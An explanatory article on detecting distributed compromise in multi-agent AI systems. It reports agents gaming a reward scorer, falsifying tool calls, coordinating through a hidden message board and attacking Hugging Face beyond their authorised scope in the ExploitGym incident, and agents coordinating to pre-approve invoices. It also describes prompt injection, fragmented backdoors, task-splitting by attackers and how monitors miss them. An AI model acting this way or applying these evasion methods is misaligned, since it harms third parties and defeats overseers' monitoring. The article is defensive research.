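# Detecting distributed compromise in groups of cooperating AI agents

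## What is a distributed compromise of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step, it reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a request to use a tool. The tool's result is added to the conversation before the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share a task, exchange messages, or use common tools and memory.

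An agent is compromised when its behaviour serves an attacker's aim, or an aim that its operator did not sanction. In a distributed compromise, the evidence is spread across several agents' records, several points in time, or both, so a person who reads any one record may find nothing wrong with it. Network security has an older version of this problem, in which attackers divide a network scan among many machines and each machine sends too little traffic to stand out. With agents, the evidence consists of sentences and tool requests, which vary far more than network packets even in normal operation.

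### The parts of a multi-agent system

A company might hand its incoming invoices to four agents. An orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, receives the day's batch. A reader agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each invoice. A checker agent compares these details with the company's supplier register. A payer agent sends the money. Anthropic built its research product the same way. A lead agent breaks up a question and creates subagents, each of which works in its own context (the text available to the model) and returns a condensed result.

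A tool call is a structured request from an agent to a program outside the model. It contains the tool's name and arguments, and the program sends back a result. When the payer calls the bank tool with a supplier number, an amount and an account number, the tool transfers the money. Shared memory is a store that several agents can read and write. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes systems in which agents pass findings to each other through such a store with no coordinator in between. In the invoice system, shared memory holds notes on suppliers, such as a new address or a preferred currency.

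A trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent dashboard, describes a recorded session in which a main agent and two subagents produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls in 97 seconds. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for a single turn of work within a longer session. An event on Monday and its consequence on Thursday are therefore in different traces, which someone has to join.

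### One poisoned invoice

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, an invoice in a real supplier's name might include a line, meant for software rather than people, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts department has confirmed the change.

| Agent | What its trace contains | Why it looks routine |
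|---|---|---|
| Reader | Supplier, amount and a new account number; a note in shared memory, "bank change confirmed" | Suppliers do change banks, and writing such notes is the reader's job |
| Orchestrator | The reader's summary; an instruction to the checker to use the updated details | Passing on results is what an orchestrator does |
| Checker | A match for the supplier, a mismatch in the account, the note, an approval | The mismatch has an explanation on file |
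| Payer | An approved payment of an ordinary size | The approval is there |

The problem becomes visible only when someone traces the word "confirmed" back to its source. The checker got it from shared memory, the reader had put it there, and the reader got it from the invoice itself. Nobody called the supplier. The note also stays in memory after the batch is finished. When a genuine invoice from the same supplier arrives the next month, the payment goes to the attacker's account, even though that day's traces contain no injected text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this pattern in general terms. The injection looks like a normal memory write, the exploitation looks like a normal memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

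The checker and the payer might go along because the work is divided between agents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe one agent building the arguments of a tool call from untrusted data and another executing the call. The second agent takes the values as valid because it lacks the context to question them. Summaries make this worse, since details often drop out after a few hand-offs, as Anthropic warns. This explains how such a failure could happen, but not how often it does. Nguyen and colleagues produced their list of threats by prompting a generative model and having a certified professional review the output, so it is a list of plausible failures.

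Many compromises are not distributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a summary of a public list of risks by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of an attacker who tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. That email alone may be enough evidence for a monitor to detect the compromise.

### Four cases that need separate treatment

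**One compromised agent influences the others.** The poisoned invoice is an example. Chu describes the same thing at the scale of a company, where a single compromised subagent spreads malicious intent through agents' trust in their peers. This kind of compromise leaves an entry point, which in the invoice example is the line injected into the reader's input, and a trail of messages and memory entries through which other agents' behaviour then changes. Timing is also evidence, because the checker's odd approval must come after the reader's note.

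**An attacker can split an attack over several agents** so that no agent handles all of it. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, study what they call a distributed backdoor, in which several agents each produce a harmless-looking fragment and a final agent assembles the fragments into a malicious program and runs it. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which the run looks successful and an external step assembles the fragments after it has finished. In the invoice system, the fragments might be odd reference numbers on three invoices that a reporting script later joins together. The evidence is the assembled object and the way the pieces fit together. The agents need not influence one another at any point, so a search for influence can find nothing.

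**A hostile user spreads a task over many accounts.** Each agent in this case faithfully does what its customer asks. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for testing in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Only the orchestrator was given the harmful goal. It gave subagents narrow jobs worded as ordinary engineering, and the monitor received only the subagents' contexts. Attackers had already used the method in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. An invoice version would take place at the firm that sells the company its software. A fraudster opens twenty customer accounts there, has one agent describe how a certain supplier lays out its invoices, has another draft a polite letter about new bank details, and so on. The remaining sign of the attack is the relation between requests from accounts with no declared connection,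 which only the provider is in a position to notice.

**Agents can begin unsanctioned coordination without an outside attacker.** Suppose the operator scores the reader and the checker on how few invoices they leave open. The reader starts to tag invoices "pre-verified" and the checker starts to approve whatever has the tag, though nobody told either of them to do it. There is no poisoned input for an investigator to find, so the evidence is a regular pattern in the exchanges between the two agents and a change from how they worked before. Anthropic, writing about ordinary engineering problems, reports that its multi-agent systems show behaviours that nobody programmed, and concludes that developers must understand patterns of interaction as well as individual agents. The nearest category in Chu is drift, which is harmful behaviour that builds up with no discrete payload and that, in Chu's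 view, only monitoring over hundreds of sessions can detect. The match is loose because drift can also happen in a lone agent. There is also little research on such slow threats. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold, and only 9 of the 144 resulting classifications fell among the slow threats to coordination, supply chains and governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the count is approximate.

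Detection results for one of these cases may not apply to another. The monitor of Brown and colleagues groups similar requests from different accounts. The reader, the checker and the payer do dissimilar work by design, so their requests give the monitor much less similarity to group by. Hu and Wang ran their main experiments on three fragments within a single episode, and they explicitly exclude assembly across sessions from their claim. Neither team tested agents that coordinate of their own accord.

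### Isolated, systemic and escalating deviations

An operator who notices strange behaviour seldom knows at first which case it is, or whether anyone attacked at all, so it helps to have terms that describe the behaviour without implying a cause.

An isolated deviation is a departure from normal behaviour that stays within one agent. For example, the reader agent might begin to misread decimal commas and turn €82,00 into €8,200 while the other agents work as before. A systemic deviation is a departure that many agents share, whatever its cause. For example, all four agents might write shorter notes and approve more quickly after the operator moves them to a new model version. A poisoned note in shared memory could have much the same effect. So could a harmless edit to the orchestrator's instructions, since Anthropic has observed that small changes to a lead agent can unpredictably change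 how its subagents behave.

Escalation is growth over time in a deviation's severity, its access, or the number of agents it affects. Severity grows if the first diverted payment is €200 and the third is €9,000. Access grows if the payer then obtains permission to pay without a second approval. The number of affected agents grows when the checker, which had made an exception for one supplier, starts to approve others without proper checks. Each can grow without the others, so a compromise confined to one agent can still escalate badly as the sums increase.

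The poisoned invoice first causes an isolated deviation in the agent that reads it. The deviation becomes systemic once the other agents act on the note, which is one reason to catch it early.

### Local, cross-agent and stateful monitors

A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads agents' records and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A local monitor judges one step, one message or one agent's context at a time. Hu and Wang's local monitors score single fragments, whereas the "standard monitor" of Brown and colleagues reads an agent's whole current context. On the invoice batch, either kind has a fair chance of catching the injected line in the reader's input if the wording is crude, but the payer's trace shows it only an approved payment.

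A cross-agent monitor evaluates the records of several agents together. Given all four traces, it could establish that the invoice is the only source of "bank change confirmed". This requires records that can be linked across agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for such records, has fields for an agent's identifier and for the conversation it took part in.

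A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier steps or sessions and uses it in later judgements. One unexplained change to a supplier's bank account is weak evidence, but a stateful monitor can keep a record of it. If a third supplier's account changes within the month with only an invoice to support it, the monitor can consider all three changes together. Giving a monitor a longer history to read does not make it stateful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent spread a covert side task over a series of proposed code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, and only a stateful monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it. A monitor can be both cross-agent and stateful, like the one Brown and colleagues built.

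### Measures of detection

Suppose the invoice system has processed 1,010 batches, of which attackers poisoned 10. A monitor flags 8 of the poisoned batches and 20 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. But 20 of its 28 alarms are false, because attacks are so rare that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

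Recall and the false-positive rate need to be considered together, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a rough measure of advantage, which is 78 percentage points here and zero for a monitor that flags at random. Brown and colleagues simulated two traffic mixes. In the harder one, with a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, their stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, and the best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. At that rate, a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, a size they give as an example, would produce about 400 wrongful refusals. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the monitor has many chances to catch a long campaign, and recall per request would probably be lower.

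AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to monitors that give each case a score. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless case, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. If two poisoned batches score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the poisoned batch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The measure is convenient because it needs no alarm threshold, but operators have to set one, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at the low false-positive rates they can tolerate. A high AUROC can also come from a superficial feature of the data. On R-Judge, a benchmark for safety monitors, Hu and Wang found that a classifier that used only the length of each record reached an AUROC of 0.940. Its AUROC fell to chance when they matched the attacks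 to the harmless records in length.

Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, between the start of a compromise and the alarm. If the reader opens the poisoned invoice at step 4 and the payer sends the money at step 12, an alarm at step 9 has a delay of 5 steps and is early enough to stop the payment. An alarm at step 19 has a delay of 15 steps and is too late, but both alarms count equally towards recall. Brown and colleagues measure delay as the number of attacker turns before the first flagged one, and they enter the full length of the run for a missed campaign. If they left out the misses, a monitor that caught only the easy cases would look fast.

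## Why can every agent look normal while the group is compromised?

A monitor can tell an attack from harmless work only if the records it reads differ between the two. When several agents share a task, an attack can leave each agent's record almost unchanged, even though the combined records look very different from those of harmless work. The attacker may have divided the attack among the agents, kept each agent's deviation small, or spread the steps over time. Sometimes nobody planned it this way, and the harm comes from a combination of steps that were each allowed.

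### Where the evidence goes

Suppose one agent in the invoice system can read the suppliers' bank details but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another can email outsiders but cannot access the details. An audit of either agent alone finds no way for it to leak them, but they can leak once the first agent passes the second a summary that includes them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces this pattern to its simplest form, in which two agents have one capability each and a forbidden result requires both. Spera, a company researcher with a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the counterexample is not new mathematics. The paper's data may be more useful. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the count does not measure how often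 an attacker could exploit them.

Certifying agents one at a time does not help much either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives an example in which agent A1 is harmful only with B1, and A2 only with B2. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so a certificate that covers every safe pair must cover all four agents, including A1 and B1, which are harmful together. Refusing to certify A1 would prevent this, but it would also exclude an agent that is harmless with everyone except B1. A monitor that read every agent's context would reduce the problem to the single-agent case, but agents may belong to different companies, and then nobody can run such a monitor.

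Dilution spreads an attack across agents so that each agent's behavior usually stays below the alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor gives each agent's daily record a suspicion score, harmless scores follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold so that 2% of harmless records exceed it. An attack that raises an agent's score by half a standard deviation then sets off the alarm on only about 6% of the affected records. If the attack raises twenty agents' scores by that much, and the scores are otherwise independent, a monitor that adds them up would catch 57% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, but no local monitor computes that sum. Brown and colleagues try to recover this kind of evidence with a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts.

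Evidence can also be separated by time, as it was when the poisoned note waited in shared memory for next month's invoice. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes guardrails that judge each message with no memory of earlier turns, earlier sessions or sibling agents. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves a limit on monitoring when the evidence is missing entirely. It compares two versions of a task that differ only in one decisive fact. Until that fact appears in the agent's context, the context has the same distribution in both versions, so every monitor of the context has an AUROC of 0.5. This applies even to monitors of the model's internal activations, because the context and the model's weights determine those activations. For the payer in the second month, the decisive fact is that nobody phoned the supplier in the first. The payer's trace doesn't contain this fact, so someone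 has to get it another way, for example by phoning the supplier before the payment goes out.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) is about workflows in which every step complies with policy but the whole sequence breaks it. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy slots affect what it offers. A single proposal for Tuesday at ten cannot break this rule. The breach shows only when someone compares two runs in which the same slots are free but the private reasons differ, and sees that the assistant offered different slots. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions when they judged them one by one, but flagged the two runs when they could read both.

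Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot detect any violation of this kind if it never raises a false alarm. An operator who accepts false alarms could stop the leak by blocking every proposal once the assistant has read a private reason, but this would also block most legitimate scheduling. Combinations of disclosures within a single run are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs, a live agent made disclosures that together went beyond the user's consent, and a guard that tracked the combination eliminated the problem without comparing runs. All of this work concerns one agent, whereas in a multi-agent system the two runs that need comparing may also belong to different agents.

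The way an orchestrator divides work can hide a harmful purpose even from the orchestrator itself. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a test on 80 tasks with GPT-5 as the orchestrator. It blocked 5 tasks when it had to hand out very small subtasks. It blocked 15 when one large subtask was enough, apparently because it had to write out the whole plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money. The model and the tasks were the same, so dividing the work more finely probably removed evidence of harm. But the orchestrator still let 65 tasks through when one large subtask was enough, so a complete plan does not guarantee that any agent will object to it.

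### How much one record can reveal

The information any monitor can get from a single record has a precise limit. Suppose the payer has three kinds of records, with these frequencies.

| Payer's record | Harmless batches | Poisoned batches |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without a remark | 90% | 80% |
| Approval with a remark | 8% | 12% |
| Approval by override | 2% | 8% |

A monitor that flags only overrides has a recall of 8% and a false-positive rate of 2%, an advantage of 6 percentage points. If it also flags remarks, its recall is 20%, its false-positive rate is 10%, and its advantage is 10 points. Flagging everything reduces the advantage to zero. Each kind of record flagged adds its share of the poisoned batches to recall and its share of the harmless batches to the false-positive rate, so the best rule flags only the kinds that are more common under attack. Its advantage is the sum of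 the differences between those shares, 6 points for overrides and 4 for remarks, and no other rule can get more than these 10 points from the same records.

Statisticians call this sum the total variation distance, or TV, between the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. In general:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The inequality holds for every monitor that reads only this record. Random choices do not help, because a random rule is an average of fixed rules. The best monitor compares the record's probability under attack with its probability in harmless operation, and flags the record if the first is larger. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a lecture text, presents this old result together with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about tests between two hypotheses. The argument does not depend on how the monitor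 works, so the same limit applies to a more capable model that reads the same record. If TV is zero, recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the monitor does no better than guessing.

For two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, the formula in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) gives a TV of about 0.20, which means the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most about 20 percentage points. To get that full gap, an operator would have to flag 40% of harmless records. An operator limited to flagging 2% would lose most of it, which helps explain the dilution example.

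Hu and Wang derive a matching limit on AUROC, which cannot exceed ½ + TV − ½TV². With a TV of 0.20, that is 0.68. If a monitor achieves an AUROC of 0.8, the records must differ, with a TV of at least 0.3. The records may still differ when the AUROC is only 0.5, because a better monitor of the same record might find a difference.

Running a local monitor on every agent and raising an alarm if any monitor fires does not avoid the limit. If three monitors each have a 5% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, about 14% of harmless runs set off an alarm. Hu and Wang show that this scheme's recall is at most the sum of the agents' false-positive rates plus the sum of their TVs. If every TV is zero, the three monitors together catch at most 15% of attacks, and they can catch more only by raising more false alarms.

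### Two agents and a fair coin

Two bits are enough to produce the opposite extreme, in which single records are useless and pairs are very informative. Suppose the reader opens each summary with either the supplier's name or the amount, and the checker ends each reply with either "approved" or "OK". Each choice is one bit, 0 for the first option and 1 for the second. Normally, each agent picks either option with equal probability, independently of the other agent. Under attack, the checker's bit always equals the reader's.

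The reader's and checker's records are each a series of fair coin tosses, both in harmless operation and under the attack. The TV for either record alone is zero, even if the monitor collects it for a year. For a pair of bits, one from each record, harmless operation gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 a probability of ¼ each. The attack gives 00 and 11 a probability of ½ each and never produces 01 or 10. Since 00 and 11 are each ¼ more likely under the attack, the TV for the pair is ½. A monitor that flags every matching pair catches every attack but also flags half of the harmless pairs.

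If the monitor watches ten tasks and raises an alarm only when all ten pairs match, it has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. This is because the pairs always match under attack, while in harmless operation all ten match with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After n pairs, the total variation distance (TV) between the two cases is 1 − (½)ⁿ, which quickly approaches perfect separation even though neither agent's bits look any more suspicious on their own.

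The example makes the monitor's job easier by specifying exactly which bits to compare and assuming that healthy agents are independent. Real agents read the same invoices and often run on the same model, so they agree for innocent reasons. If healthy agents match 90% of the time, ten matches in a row occur by chance in 35% of harmless runs. The monitor then needs 66 matches in a row to return to a false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,024.

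### Hu and Wang's observability boundary

Hu and Wang apply the total variation limit to the distributed backdoors described earlier, in which several agents each produce a harmless-looking fragment of a program. They call the limit the observability boundary. A monitor can catch only what differs from harmless traffic in its view, meaning the records it receives and their form. The proof assumes that each fragment, in the monitored view, has nearly the same distribution as harmless text in the same position. Under that assumption, the limit holds regardless of the monitor's computing power, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the assembled program or scores the fragments jointly. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can produce fragments that meet the assumption.

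In their main testbed, Hu and Wang used a published attack called Collaborative Shadows, with three fragments per run. They made the fragments look increasingly like ordinary prose and measured the AUROC of three monitors. The first monitor tracks visible links between an untrusted source and a sensitive action, the second scores each step by statistics such as length and vocabulary, and the third reads the assembled fragments.

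| Appearance of the fragments | Link tracking | Per-step monitor | Assembled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw encoded text | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Encoded text mixed with words | 0.500 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Hexadecimal text | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Half natural words | 0.500 | 0.633 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary sentences | 0.500 | 0.602 | 1.000 |

Splitting the program did not defeat the per-step monitor, which did very well when the fragments looked odd but lost most of its signal when they read like prose. Its AUROC in the latter case was 0.602, still somewhat above chance. The perfect scores in the last column come from a rule that checks the fragments for a known marker, so they confirm that the pieces fit together but don't predict how well a deployed monitor would perform.

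A test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, is better evidence that a strong detector can fail too. AgentDojo's neural detector gave the prose-like fragments an average score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for harmless text, and caught none of them at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% or 10%.

Hu and Wang tested whether a monitor could recover the signal without knowing the marker. They trained it only on harmless runs and gave it seven features of the combined text, mainly how much of it resembled code. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.874 across four ways of wrapping the fragments. When they removed the feature for code-like text, the AUROC dropped to 0.465. A version also trained on attacks reached 1.000 on wrappings that were not in its training data.

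Two details make the 0.874 less impressive. First, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor caught only 25% of the attacks, so it ranks cases well but makes a poor alarm. Second, each fragment in this test was a continuous slice of Python code. The statistical per-step monitor did no better than chance, but Hu and Wang report that a simple per-fragment check for code reached an AUROC of 1.000. A better local monitor would therefore have been enough in this test, without assembling the fragments.

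In the end-to-end runs, where real models carried out the attack, prose-like attacks succeeded 58% to 100% of the time without a defence, depending on which of four open models the agents used. Neither link tracking nor the per-step monitor reduced these rates. A gate that decoded and inspected the assembled program just before execution blocked all 50 attacks for every model, but Hu and Wang had given it the family of encodings in advance. They treat it as an upper bound rather than a deployable defence.

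Monitors that read all the fragments without this help did badly on the same 50 attacks.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All fragments, no decoding | 0 |
| All fragments, common decoders | 0 |
| All fragments, a language model proposing reconstructions | 6 |
| All fragments, AgentDojo's neural detector | 10 |
| Decoding gate with the encoding family supplied | 50 |

The full trace contained every piece, but these monitors could not interpret it because the encoding turned code into ordinary-looking words, leaving nothing for standard decoders to decode. Hu and Wang found the same split between decoding and non-decoding monitors when they used a second published encoding scheme.

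When asked only whether the fragments concealed something, the language model answered yes for 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless runs. Hu and Wang did not use this answer as the alarm and scored only the model's reconstructions, which were hardly better than chance. A false-positive rate of 34% is too high for practical use, but the 42-point difference suggests that the fragments, read together, could be distinguished to some extent from harmless traffic, and that a better monitor of the full trace might do better without the encoding.

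The monitor without a decoder also failed when the harmless traffic contained real code. It ranked that traffic as more suspicious than the attack, and its AUROC fell to 0.090. The strict version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.956 for code but only 0.406 for a harmful instruction in natural language, with no program to assemble. That comparison rests on a single pair of payloads, but the monitor looks for code, so it would likely have the same problem with other attacks that contain none. Hu and Wang leave open what a monitor should look for when agents assemble a plan, a false belief or a set of permissions. The decoding gate also depends on an assembly step that it can intercept, and in the variant studied in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assembly happens only after the run has finished.

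### A harmful plan from an unmodified pipeline

Hu and Wang's attacker has to place fragments in the system. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues from a 2026 AAAI symposium, studies an attacker who only submits one ordinary-sounding request. An employee asks for a continuous feed of customer account data to an online dashboard, so that the board can read it on personal devices. The orchestrator has one agent extract the records, another reformat them, and a third publish them with an external refresh. Each subtask is routine office work, but together they send personal data outside the company without the approval that company policy requires.

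Ahad and colleagues tested 14 such requests from finance, information security and human resources, in a pipeline where prompted models simulated the agents. A language model wrote the requests and was told to make them sound legitimate and to avoid 16 terms that suggest harm, such as "hack" and "exploit". None of the 14 requests set off the input filter, and none of the 42 subtasks set off either of the two classifiers that could block them. The team counted 10 of the 14 plans as confirmed attacks. With a smaller model as the orchestrator, they counted only 5, and they conclude that better planners are more exposed. The evidence for this is weak, because they compared only two models and the smaller one produced a plan for only 9 of the requests.

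The proposed defence checks the whole plan before any agent starts work. A language model judges whether the plan violates policy and must name the clause, while fixed rules track data from bulk retrieval to external destinations. Together they caught all 10 confirmed attacks and flagged none of 8 harmless plans. The detection result is partly circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the same language model had classified it as unsafe. The fixed rules, a more independent check, flagged 9 of the 10. Zero false alarms in eight harmless plans is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 37%.

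The team also claims that no improved classifier of single subtasks could close the gap. Their proof shows only that a plan passes when every subtask scores below the threshold, which is true by definition. Their data suggest the opposite. A language model prompted to look for violations in single steps found one in each of the 14 plans, so the deployed classifiers missed detectable evidence, and these requests are not clean examples of harm that is invisible in every part. Checking the plan as a whole still seems sensible, since the model found violations that arise only from the combination of steps in 13 of the 14.

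### Would a stronger local monitor be enough?

A better local monitor is often enough when the parts of an attack leave a visible trace. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes 582 test conversations in which a user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocuous requests. A monitor that read only the agent's current message reached an AUROC of 0.904 and caught 78% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. One that read the whole conversation reached 0.960 and caught 96%. The first monitor caught most of the attacks because the agent wrote out its reasoning and tool calls, and nobody had optimised the conversations to keep these from eventually looking harmful.

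Hu and Wang's data give a similar reason not to give up on local evidence too soon. In one series of tests, the per-step monitor had an AUROC of 0.000 when they divided the attack into two, three or five pieces. The monitor failed completely as used, but reversing its scale would have separated attacks from harmless runs perfectly, because an AUROC of zero means that every attack scored as less suspicious than every harmless run. With ten pieces, the same monitor reached 0.972 without reversal. The fragments in this series evidently did differ from harmless text, but the monitor was measuring the wrong difference.

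*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates missing evidence from unused evidence by precisely controlling the total variation distance (TV) between normal and leaking replies. In the test, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant replies with either that customer's detail or another customer's. If the two are interchangeable addresses, a single reply has the same distribution in both cases, so the TV is zero. Xu then raises the TV by making some of the leaked details the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address. At a TV of 1, every leaked detail has the wrong type, and a 20-line program that checks the type of the answer detects all the leaks.

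Nine language models judged the same replies. At a TV of zero they all performed at chance, since no monitor can do better there. At a TV of 1 they averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of harmless cases that a monitor passes). Larger models were not detectably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of size. In a comparison at the same TV, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, but it left them at chance where the TV was zero. Xu tested models up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may well detect a blood group in an address field unprompted, but they cannot do better than chance on the interchangeable addresses.

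More reasoning about the same record did not help with those either. Xu told models to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different, and to compare the two answers. They scored 50.4%. When Xu reran the request with different data and gave the models both answers and the rule for comparing them, they scored 90.0%.

Even then, detection depends on which part of the answers the monitor compares. A monitor that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of the leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of those elsewhere in the reply. One that compared the entire reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

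## What did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about detection?

Three incidents since the autumn of 2025 have involved groups of agents that did harmful or unapproved things together. A hacking group divided a spying campaign among agents so that each agent's job looked routine. OpenAI was testing agents separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked another company. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, agents used accounts that agents in other test runs had created. The spying campaign comes closest to the problem described so far, in which each record looks ordinary. In the OpenAI incident, many individual records contained blatant evidence, but the monitors most likely to catch it were not running.

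### An espionage campaign divided into routine tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an analysis for the research charity Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how the group had Claude break the campaign into benign-looking subtasks and then gave these to other Claude agents. A subagent's record might contain only a request to list the services running on a server, which security staff make every day. The intrusion became visible when someone looked at the subtasks together or read the orchestrator's plan.

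Anthropic itself noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. The activity stood out because it continued over many sessions. Anthropic then took about ten days to work out the campaign's extent. These dates don't show how long detection took, because they don't include the date of the first malicious session.

Anderson writes that Anthropic's monitoring failed when the attackers divided the work. This is a fair description of its monitoring of single requests, which let the campaign start, but Anthropic eventually found the campaign by joining evidence across sessions. Nobody outside the company can tell how reliable this kind of discovery is, because undetected campaigns don't appear in any report, and recall can't be estimated from one success and an unknown number of misses.

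Anderson also cites an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that checked each agent's records separately failed against attacks divided among agents. To his knowledge, all current monitoring protocols check records this way. The cross-account monitor of Brown and colleagues is an exception, at least in research. The discovery of GTG-1002 suggests that Anthropic could also connect sessions somehow, though perhaps by relying heavily on human investigators.

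### Twelve hundred agents on an improvised message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated virtual computer, or sandbox. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages in Artifactory, the store where agents got software packages.

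OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

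How suspicious an agent looked depended on which of its records someone read. Agents posted messages by creating directories in the store and putting the text in the directory names, which required only the permissions for installing packages. When OpenAI copied the part of the store that served as the board, it held about 20 million files and directories, and roughly 1.2 million of their names began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. A monitor might have noticed the volume or the odd names, but would have learned little from one new directory.

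The transcripts revealed far more, because they included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and that attacking it was arguably unauthorised. A local monitor that read such a passage would have had good reason to raise an alarm. The total variation distance between these transcripts and harmless ones must have been large, unlike in the coin-toss example.

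Joining the records still added a lot of information. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that one coordinating agent had sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents also recruited peers for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task but might give the other agents useful information about the scorer. In a table of test results, the recruit's run would appear as an ordinary crash or failure, but the recruiting messages show why it failed.

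The joined records were hard to interpret, even with the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents under investigation had falsified in small tests.

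### The alarms that OpenAI received

OpenAI's staff and security tools noticed parts of this activity several times before anyone understood the whole. Agents in training runs had started leaving each other messages in the package store on 12 May, before the July board.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response remained unaware of the board |
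| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for reachable network services; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the store; responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which cleared the board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
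| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and locked the agents out | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
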